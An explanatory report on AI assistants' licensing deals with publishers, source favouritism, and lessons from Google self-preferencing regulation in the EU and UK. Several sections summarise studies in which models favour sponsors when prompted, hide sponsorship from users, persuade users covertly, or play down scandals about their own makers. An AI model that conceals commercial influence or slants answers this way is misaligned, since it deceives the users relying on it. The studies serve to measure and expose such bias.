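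Few websites appear to have left Google's AI Overviews, even after Google made it easier. Sites once had to give up search traffic to keep their content out. After an order from the British competition regulator, Google introduced a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews without affecting its search ranking, and opened it to all sites on 31 August 2026. Liu compared about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers with 180,000 that did not. A week after the setting opened to all sites, more than 99.5% of the blocking sites with enough data were still appearing in AI Overviews, and there was no sign of a wider exit by mid-November.

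Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred that a site had withdrawn if it kept its search ranking but was no longer cited. A sizable exit should still have been visible. Liu concludes that these sites stayed by choice. They seem to object to supplying training data, which brings them little, but not to being cited, which brings some visitors.

Each publisher may do best by staying, even if all of them would do better by leaving together. Liu cites two experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. A publisher that leaves on its own doesn't get those clicks back, because Google can answer from a competitor's page.

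Large publishers still seem to face fairly little pressure to sign with an AI company. Liu cites a study that found referrals in only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Losing half of its referrals from Perplexity does little harm to a newspaper that gets most of its readers elsewhere, though the harm will grow if people replace search with assistants.

AI companies rarely offer small publishers a deal, so most must either let the crawler in for nothing or block it and lose whatever readers it would have brought. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* warns that exclusion from AI systems could mean "near invisibility" for local outlets.

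Users lose out in either case. If the Harwick Gazette freely decides to block an assistant, a resident who asks it about the tap water may miss the notice to boil it. If the Gazette lets the crawler in for fear of disappearing, the resident may get the warning, but the Gazette earns nothing from the answer and might be unable to afford a reporter the next time the water is contaminated. Local publishers and unions made a similar argument to a court in November, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026).

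### What collective licensing could change

Under collective licensing, many publishers offer their work through one organisation, and an AI company pays for all of it with a single contract. The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called RSL, signed its first customer, Yahoo, in November 2026. Yahoo will pay an undisclosed blanket fee, linked to revenue, to use members' content in its AI search engine Scout, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective accepts publishers of any size and has more than 3,000 media brands and publishers, according to 久遠 (2026) in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*.

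Such a licence could remove two reasons for leaving out a paper like the Gazette. The AI company would have permission to use the paper's articles without negotiating a separate contract. It would also pay the same fee however many articles it used, so choosing a different source would save no money.

The collective would probably not bring a small newspaper much money. It divides the fee according to how a licensee uses each publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), writing in Nieman Lab, quotes an example in which content used to check a fact might earn less than election results displayed with credit to the Associated Press. If a company paid $10 million a year and the Gazette accounted for one in every 100,000 uses, all of equal value, the Gazette would receive $100. A minimum payment for each member would help, but it would leave less for the publishers whose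 work the assistant uses most.

A licence also doesn't ensure that an assistant will find or cite an outlet's work. If the assistant's search tool never retrieves the Gazette's notice, the resident is no better informed, and the Gazette earns nothing for the notice.

The largest AI companies may not want to join, because they already have deals with many of the publishers they most need and can use much of the open web for free. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they could threaten to withdraw together, since an assistant can easily replace one newspaper but not 3,000. But if they carried out that threat, users would lose far more sources at once than when publishers leave one by one.

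## Whether the wording of answers tilts too

Citation counts show which sources an assistant links to, but not what it tells the user. Two answers can cite the same newspaper and leave different impressions, and an answer can favour a partner without citing it.

A content deal could tilt the wording of answers in three ways. Answers could adopt the emphasis of a partner's articles, the AI company could instruct its model to favour the partner, or training could bias the model towards certain companies. Researchers have studied all three, but mostly with advertisers, political causes or the AI companies themselves in place of publishers.

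### Emphasis that comes from the sources

An accurate summary of one newspaper's report will usually stress what that newspaper stressed. Suppose the Courier opens its report on the Harwick contamination with the water company's £2 million repair programme, while the Gazette opens with the 300 people who fell ill. Both reports are true, and an assistant could summarise either accurately. But a resident who read only the summary of the Courier's report might not realise how serious the contamination had been.

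The opening of an article matters a great deal because ChatGPT often receives little else. Some licences seem to impose word limits, which may reduce a partner's influence.

Rewriting may also remove some of a source's slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports this effect for summaries by AI browsers. But a summary can't supply a fact that the article left out. If the Courier's owner held shares in the water company and the paper ignored the illnesses, an assistant that read only the Courier would leave out the illnesses too.

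The mix of sources can change with very little prompting. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) put five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections to six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models could search and open pages before answering, and the search always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Hagar varied only the stored memory about the user, which was empty in some trials and in others held a single sentence, such as "The user likes to read" followed by the name of a publisher, with no instruction about how to use it.

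Over 3,000 trials, naming a publisher made it 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. When the named publisher was right-leaning, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that cited it in the first three rose from 24% to 78%. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect. The GPT models normally cited about three of the ten articles, so the named publisher often replaced another. The Claude models cited about seven, and mostly moved the named publisher up the list.

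The experiment shows how easily the choice of sources can be changed, but it is not evidence that AI companies change it to favour their partners. Hagar used open research software rather than a commercial assistant, and the sentence described what the user liked, which is a reasonable thing for an assistant to take into account. But AI companies also write text that their models receive before every answer. A list of preferred publishers in that text might have a similar effect, and users wouldn't see the list.

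Hagar measured citations rather than wording, but some of the changes in citations could affect what a user learns. When the memory said that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited such articles.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

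A company can steer its assistant through a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before the user's question. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* to test 23 models as travel agents. The prompt encouraged the model to favour airlines that paid commission, but did not require it to. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsoring airline's flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

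Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they did not disclose that it was sponsored in about 65% of cases on average, and did not disclose its price in 21%. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a fact-checker looking only for errors would have missed this favouritism.

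When a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the prompt promoted payday lenders, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested one, while all the other models in that test did so at least 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. Someone reading the news could try asking an assistant to list what each newspaper reported before summarising the story, although the experiment covered only flights.

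The measured rate of concealment depends heavily on the method. Maier and colleagues used an AI model to judge the answers. At first, the judge was also given the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the prompt, so it counted the sponsorship as disclosed and the concealment rate was 3%. When the judge was given only what the user would see, the rate was about 70%.

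Newer models may be more honest. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under one of six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship. It then compared the models' reports to the user with what the models had done. Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading reports in the cases the AI judge could decide, GPT-6 Astra gave few, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most. These totals combine all six pressures, so they don't show how well the models resisted sponsors.

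Models may also respond to commercial signals in the pages they read. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes earlier work by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents reacted differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the shopping platform. It also cautions that the product a model selects does not measure how much a person benefits. Wu's flight test largely avoids this problem because the two flights differed mainly in price.

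There is no public evidence that an AI company instructs its assistant to praise or protect its partners. The experiments suggest that such an instruction would often work, even if it were phrased as a suggestion. A real instruction might differ from the prompts in these experiments. For example, a company that promised to "highlight" a newspaper's journalism could tell its model to mention the newspaper by name when its reporting is relevant. The answer might then present the newspaper as an authority without saying anything false about its competitors.

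### Whether users notice and choose differently

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether this kind of favouritism affects people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five models. The system randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

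| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the chatbot had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot openly tried to persuade them reported any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot hid its intent.

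Changing how the chatbot talked about sponsored books had a large effect on which books people chose, while listing those books first had little. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every case, but people's choice of them was more closely linked to two other features of its answers. It added warnings and reservations to its descriptions of the other books, and it kept those descriptions short and flat. If the same holds for news, an assistant could favour a partner mostly by describing other outlets' reporting flatly or with reservations, and a study that looked only for praise of partners would miss much of the effect.

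People who chose a sponsored book did not seem to regret it much. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of these participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. But choosing a novel is a low-stakes decision, and a person can enjoy a second-best one.

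Persuasion is much harder when the user hasn't asked for advice. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a custom-built chatbot. After a month of ordinary use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

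The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect of the covert persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

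One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the difference, because even among people who received at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

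Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, people in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking a larger effect would have to persuade more often or more forcefully, which would make the persuasion easier to detect. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by repeating the same questions over time.

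These results suggest that a faint slant, scattered across answers about other subjects, would change few minds. But an assistant draws on a partner's article when the user has asked about the article's subject, so any slant could directly affect the answer. In a pilot for the same study, which is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health, searching for and citing sources that supported this view, and gave the rest a balanced account.

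The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion on basic income. The effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and was indistinguishable from zero nine weeks after the pilot ended. The pilot changed the wording and the sources together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The results suggest that a slanted answer can influence people who have asked about the subject, at least for a few weeks.

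For shopping, the experiment with books may be a better comparison. Buying guides and similar pages get most of the citations that go to publishers with deals. Many people who ask for buying advice will have no strong opinion beforehand. An assistant that only repeated a partner's buying guide would probably influence them less than a chatbot that was trying to sell, but it would not need to create an opportunity to persuade them, because they want a recommendation.

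### Preferences learned in training

A model can also favour a company without being told to, because of what it learned in training. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models almost always recommended their favourite brands when the products were otherwise identical, but those brands stopped dominating as soon as the products differed in quality. But *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as search agents and found that they favoured some sources even when items from other sources met the user's requirements equally well, and sometimes when those items met them better.

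The two findings are compatible if models rely on a familiar name when they lack better information. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, supplying the missing information reduced the preference. That information is often missing for news, because a short excerpt shows little about how thorough the reporting was.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also concludes that hidden preferences about sources influence what models write. In one test, models had to rank two news outlets by their journalistic standards. A training licence could conceivably strengthen such a preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* found that further training could create or reduce a preference, depending on which sources the training examples linked to satisfactory results. But neither study tested whether a content deal has this effect.

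The closest evidence about corporate loyalty comes from Finke and Casper (2026), who tested in *Corporate Loyalty* whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They chose three models from each of seven companies and collected 206 negative news stories about those companies, mostly from The New York Times or from links on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

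Finke and Casper asked the models about the stories using 25 question templates. Some were neutral, such as a request for a summary. Others asked whether the article left out something important, whether the user should boycott the company, or whether an employee should leave it. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its position on the question and its completeness, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

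Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were about their own company, which they called partiality. They adjusted for the model, the story, the question and the judge, because some models are milder about everyone and some stories are more damaging than others. A partiality of 0 means no difference, and 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible about its own company and as unfavourable as possible about the others.

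| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. On the judges' five-point scale, the effect is about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice an effect as small as OpenAI's in a single conversation. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model tested was the least partial or tied for least partial, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

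One form of that partiality was doubting that the story was genuine. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models did this in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, but only 9% of their answers about other companies. Two of these models also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that the user should be sceptical of their analysis. No other company's models gave a similar warning.

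Finke and Casper could not determine the cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation deliberately, or by accident, for example by using documents written by its own staff. The models might also have developed the tendency by themselves. A publisher is unlikely to benefit from a bias that arises that way, since a model has no obvious reason to identify with a newspaper. The results for Google, Meta and Alibaba suggest that even a bias toward the model's own maker is avoidable.

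### Answers about the partners themselves

No published study appears to have tested whether an assistant describes its developer's publishing partners, or their owners, more favorably than other publishers. This matters because many publishers are in the news themselves. A user might ask ChatGPT whether a newspaper is trustworthy, why it dismissed its editor or whether its owner interferes with its coverage.

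Finke and Casper's method would need only a few changes. Researchers could collect negative stories about two groups of publishers of similar size, one with OpenAI deals and one without. They would ask the same questions of ChatGPT and an assistant whose maker has no deal with either group. The judges would score the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them or which publishers had deals.

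Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT's answers average 3.4 points for OpenAI's partners and 3.1 for the other publishers, while the second assistant's average 3.3 and 3.2. ChatGPT favours the partners by 0.3 points, but the second assistant also favours them by 0.1, perhaps because their scandals were milder. The difference specific to ChatGPT is 0.2 points, or 0.05 on Finke and Casper's scale. That would be slightly more than the bias towards OpenAI that they found in OpenAI's models.

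Running the test in two ways would help identify the cause. In one, both assistants would answer from the same articles, as in Hagar's experiment. In the other, they would search for themselves. If ChatGPT's answers tilted only when it did its own searching, the cause would probably be its choice of sources, which might include a partner's account of its own scandal. If the tilt remained when both assistants used the same articles, that would point to the model or its instructions.

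The researchers should use both the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's developer interface. Finke and Casper reached the models through a developer service, so their tests would miss any instructions that a company gives only to its consumer product. If the tilt appeared in the app but not in the developer version of the same model, hidden instructions would be a likely explanation.

The test would have to be large, because any bias toward a partner is probably weaker than bias toward the company that made the model. In Finke and Casper's study, Anthropic's three models alone gave about 4,600 answers. Judging by the confidence interval for OpenAI, a study of that size would have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as OpenAI's. If a publisher with no deal in the first round later signed one, repeating the test would also show whether the tilt existed before the contract.

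## Lessons from search engines that favoured their own services

For more than a decade, regulators have examined whether Google engages in self-preferencing, which means ranking its own services, such as price comparison and hotel search, above rivals' for reasons other than merit. An AI company that favours a newspaper it pays differs from Google in that it doesn't own the newspaper. The Google cases are still useful because investigators obtained internal documents and search logs, which outside researchers lack for AI assistants, and because some of the remedies have been in place for years.

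### The Google Shopping case

Google entered the European price comparison market in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which struggled against established competitors. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017) quotes the line "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal document.

From 2008, Google promoted its own comparison service and demoted its rivals. It showed its own results at or near the top of the search page, in boxes with pictures. Rival comparison sites could appear only as ordinary blue links, and Google's ranking algorithms tended to push those links down. Google designed one of these algorithms, Panda, to demote sites with little original content, a description that fits many price comparison sites. Google exempted its own service. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth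 page of results.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) explains that the Commission objected because Google did not apply the same criteria to its own service and its rivals. The Commission did not object to the algorithms or the boxes in themselves.

The ten results on the first page receive about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two receives about 1%, so few people ever reach page four. Relevance alone doesn't explain this difference, because the Commission found that moving the same page from first to third place cut its clicks by about half.

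Traffic to Google's comparison service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France. Some of that growth probably came from the rise of online shopping. The losses at rival sites are stronger evidence because they were sudden and followed the demotions. Certain sites lost 85% of their Google traffic in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and the Commission found no other explanation.

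EU law allows a company to dominate a market but not to abuse that position. The Commission therefore had to show that Google was dominant, that it had competed by means other than offering a better product, and that its conduct could harm competition. Google's share of general search exceeded 90% in most European countries. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to start treating rival comparison services the same as its own.

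Google appealed twice. In 2021 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the fine but rejected the Commission's claim that Google had also harmed competition in general search. In 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's second appeal. According to its press release (Court of Justice, 2024), a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products, but Google's conduct was illegal in this case because comparison sites needed a lot of traffic to compete, users rarely looked past the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost.

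Google argued that the Commission was in effect forcing it to give rivals access to its boxes, which EU law requires only in exceptional cases. The Court replied that the case was about discriminatory positioning and display, not access, according to *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking*, a commentary by the Italian research institute IRPA.

The courts also rejected Google's attempt to assess the boxes separately from the demotions, holding that the right comparison was with a market that had neither. Similarly, a partner in an AI assistant deal might benefit from both a live feed and a promise of prominence, and researchers who imagined removing only one could underestimate the deal's effect.

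### Why the American inquiry ended differently

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated many of the same complaints, but in January 2013 all five commissioners voted to close its search-bias inquiry without bringing a case. In their closing statement, they concluded that Google had changed its results page mainly to improve it, and that any harm to rivals was incidental. Data on users' clicks suggested that people benefited from the changes, and competing search engines had made similar ones.

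The commissioners were also reluctant to second-guess a company's product design. American antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors, and a better product often takes customers from rivals.

One of Google's voluntary commitments let websites keep their content out of its specialised services, such as local reviews, without disappearing from its main search results. Yelp had complained that Google was copying its reviews. Google's new setting for AI Overviews gives websites a similar choice.

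A 2012 staff memo, partly published by The Wall Street Journal in 2015, shows that the decision was harder than the vote suggests. The staff recommended suing Google over other practices, including its use of rivals' content, but not over its preference for its own services. They thought this preference had harmed rivals, but that Google could point to strong benefits for users. According to the memo, Google had planned to demote comparison shopping sites more widely, but narrowed the plan after the people it paid to rate search results reacted badly.

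The FTC and the European Commission reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. The FTC focused on whether Google had a good reason for its design and whether users gained from it, while the Commission focused on whether Google applied the same rules to its own service and to others. Both could have been right about the facts, because a shopping box can help the average user even if Google unfairly keeps competitors out of it.

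An AI company would find the American approach easier to satisfy. It could truthfully say that it uses a partner's feed because the text arrives quickly and in full, which often helps users. In the Harwick example, that explanation would excuse the assistant that relied on the Courier and missed the Gazette's boil-water notice.

American courts have not since adopted the European view. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the states' claim that Google had illegally disadvantaged specialised search sites, because the states lacked evidence that this harmed competition in the markets at issue. The case Google lost the following year was about its payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

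### Whether users were worse off

Lost traffic shows harm to rivals, but not necessarily to users. The best-known attempt to measure the effect on users is *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015), by Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, Tim Wu of Columbia Law School and three employees of Yelp. Wu had advised the FTC while it was investigating Google.

The study tested the box of local businesses that Google shows when people search for a restaurant or a doctor, for example. Each participant saw one of two versions of the results page, chosen at random, and clicked where they normally would. In one version, the box used only Google's own reviews and listings, as the real one did. In the other, it linked to the review sites that Google's ordinary ranking placed highest, including Yelp and TripAdvisor.

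In the first version of the paper, with 2,690 participants, people were about 45% more likely to click on the box that drew on other sites. A revised version put the figure at 40%. People also clicked more on an otherwise identical box that showed more reviews, which suggests that Google's listings were less attractive partly because they left out reviews from other sites.

Yelp was campaigning against Google and paid for the research, so it had an interest in the result. Google said the study used a flawed method and a handful of cherry-picked queries. The random assignment still makes it credible that the box caused the difference for those queries. It is less clear that the version with more clicks served users better. Someone who finds a restaurant's phone number in the box has no need to click, so a lower click rate can sometimes mean a more useful result.

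*Design of Search Engine Services* (2016), by Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai, compared searches where Google showed its Flight Search box with very similar searches where it did not. When the box appeared, clicks on advertisements rose by more than half, and clicks on ordinary results fell by about as much. Google therefore had a financial reason to show the box even if nobody used it. The study did not measure whether travellers found worse flights.

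Google argues in its defence that integrated results save people time. A traveller can see hotels, prices and a map at once, without searching again on another site. In late 2024 Google tested this by removing its hotel map and the listings below it for some users in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. It reported that people were less satisfied and that traffic to hotels fell by more than 10%, while traffic to booking sites hardly changed. Google notes in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that it published data from the test.

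The hotel test is consistent with Luca and Wu's study, because Google compared its box with no box, while Luca and Wu compared it with a box that drew on more sources. People may like having a box but prefer one in which competitors can appear. Similarly, an AI company could show that users prefer answers with its partners' journalism to answers without it, but this would not show that those answers are better than ones that treat all publishers equally.

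### The shopping auction

Google responded to the 2017 decision by letting rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping boxes. It ran its own comparison service as a separate unit, which had to bid against the others and cover its own costs.

The auction brought rivals into the boxes but sent little traffic to their own websites. A click on a product that a rival had placed there led to the shop selling it, not to the rival's comparison page, so the rivals had in effect become advertising agents for shops. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner who had fined Google, said in November 2019 that rivals were appearing in the box and shops might be getting more clicks, but that she still did not see much traffic for competing comparison services.

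An auction also gives much of the value of a placement to the company that owns the page. If a rival comparison service earns 30 cents from each click and pays Google 27 cents for it, the rival keeps 3 cents. If Google's own comparison service wins at the same price, it also keeps 3 cents, but the 27 cents it pays stay within the same company.

For AI assistants, an auction would probably be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. If publishers had to bid for citations, those that earned the most from a visit would win the links, and the Gazette could rarely outbid a national newspaper or a buying guide that earns commissions.

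The remedy also came late. The Commission opened its case in 2010, and the last appeal ended in 2024. Some rivals are still seeking compensation. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the comparison site Idealo about €465 million, and Google said it would appeal.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU designed its Digital Markets Act (DMA) to be quicker. It imposes a list of duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission has designated. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than other companies' similar services, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission no longer has to prove dominance or harm to competition.

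The duties have applied to Google Search since March 2024. The Commission opened an investigation that month and fined Google €460 million in July 2026 for breaching Article 6(5), according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. The search investigation took 28 months, compared with more than six years for the Shopping decision. But nine years after the Commission first ordered Google to treat rivals equally, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) still listed price comparison among the favoured services. The others included flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games.

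The Commission's treatment of Google's sports results panel in the decision could matter for content deals. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google fills the panel mostly with data licensed from a specific group of companies, rather than by searching all websites. The Commission therefore treated it as a separate Google service, which Google may not rank above sports sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe. Rijo argues that the same reasoning could apply to anything built mainly on licensed feeds.

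If so, a Google news answer written mostly from partners' articles might also count as a separate service. Google would then have to treat it no better than similar services from other companies. But this would not directly protect the Gazette from being left out in favour of the Courier, because Google owns neither. The Gazette would have to rely on the more general duty of fair and non-discriminatory ranking, and it is unclear whether that duty covers favouritism between two outside publishers.

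Google changed its European results on 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline. For some queries, a specialised search service such as Booking.com now appears at the top. Two more follow with fewer details, then hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as live prices. Google called this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, according to Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. It also said that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and that users in its tests often had to retype their queries.

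As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, these figures all come from Google. Google also chose how to comply, so a bad design does not prove that equal treatment is bad for users. Still, the complaint raises a real difficulty because a regulator has to decide which businesses must be treated equally. Giving Booking.com the same treatment as Google's hotel search may make a small hotel's own website harder to find. An equal-treatment rule for assistants could similarly help large websites that summarise reporting at the expense of the newspapers that produced it.

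It is also unclear whether Google has fully complied. On 26 September, five days after the deadline, a carousel of Google's travel advertisements still appeared at the top of the search results for "things to do in Brussels". *Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes this comparison, which the campaign group Initiative for Neutral Search published. One query is weak evidence, and it is for the Commission to decide whether the carousel breaches the order.

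The July decision did not find a breach involving AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and the Commission said talks would continue. Publishers have welcomed this, including in the European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026). In a separate antitrust case opened in December 2025, the Commission is examining whether Google used publishers' content in these features without appropriate compensation, according to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*.

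### Britain's fair-ranking requirement

A British rule comes closest to banning favouritism towards partners. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* bars Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with it, has any other commercial or contractual arrangement with it, or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. The requirement takes effect on 17 December 2026 and covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results.

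A content deal is a commercial arrangement, so Google could not favour its partners in AI Overviews for having signed one. Some respondents had asked the CMA to mention AI licensing deals explicitly, but it replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the wording already covered them.

Google won a narrow exemption for new features. For up to six months after launching one, it may depart from its duty to treat its own products and other companies' alike, but only as far as it needs to in order to find the right ranking. The exemption does not let Google consider content deals. However, the duty as a whole does not cover small tests before a launch or paid results.

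Google opposed parts of the plan and told the CMA, "We don't give our own products special treatment" (Google, 2026). KGI (2026), an institute at Georgetown University, thought the CMA's proposals for Google would do little to help competing search engines offer people an alternative.

The British requirement has two gaps. It applies only to Google's general search services, which do not include the Gemini app. It also probably allows Google to reward advantages that a deal brings, though it bans Google from considering the deal itself. For example, if a partner's feed makes its articles fresher, and Google prefers fresh articles from everyone, the partner benefits from a criterion that looks objective.

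The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Favouring Google's own services | Favouring a partner | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Shopping decision | Banned for price comparison | Not covered | Not covered |
| DMA, Article 6(5) | Banned | Unclear | Talks continue on AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| UK fair-ranking requirement | Banned from 17 December | Banned from 17 December | AI Overviews and AI Mode only |

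None of the three orders applies to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Siri AI, since they bind only Google and its parent company.

### Why assistants are harder to police

Google had a simpler motive than most AI companies do, because it could keep the revenue when it sent a shopper to its own service instead of a rival's. OpenAI does not earn The Guardian's subscription or advertising revenue, and if it paid the newspaper per use, it would save money by citing someone else. An investigator therefore can't assume that a deal creates a preference for the partner, and has to read the payment terms first. Those terms are confidential, whereas ownership is usually public.

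Search results also leave much better evidence of favouritism than AI answers do. The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that the highest-ranked rival usually appeared on page four. If an AI answer shows only five links and a newspaper is missing, a reader can't tell whether the assistant ranked it sixth or never found it.

A regulator would need an ordered list of the sources the assistant retrieved and any instructions about which to prefer. Companies may not keep these records for long, so the regulator would probably have to require them to store a random sample. The CMA can already demand evidence from Google, but only about the services that the CMA regulates.

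Dominance is another obstacle to using competition law against AI assistants. ChatGPT still sends publishers relatively few of their visits, so the circumstances that made Google's conduct illegal mostly don't apply yet. An assistant could mislead its users without being important enough to newspapers for competition law to apply.

Finally, assistants change faster than regulators can investigate them. In 2026 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT chose or cited sources several times within a few months. A decision about one version, issued two years later, might describe a system that no longer existed. A rule about which considerations a company may use would stay relevant longer than an order about a particular layout.

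### Equal criteria

The most promising rule to borrow is the British one, which bars a company from considering whether a publisher has a deal when it chooses sources. For assistants, the rule should cover ranking, the queries the model writes, hidden instructions and the selection of passages to cite. It should also stop a company from avoiding a partner to save on usage fees.

Judging publishers by equal criteria does not mean giving them equal shares, which harmed customers in de Cornière and Taylor's model. An assistant should be free to cite the Courier nine times out of ten if the Courier has the better article that often.

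The rule should also let the assistant use what a licence provides, such as the Courier's paywalled report on Harwick's laboratory results. The advantage of a fast, tidy feed is harder to address, but an AI company could reduce it by accepting articles in the same format from any publisher, with or without a deal. The Gazette's correction could then arrive as quickly as the Courier's, at little cost to the company.

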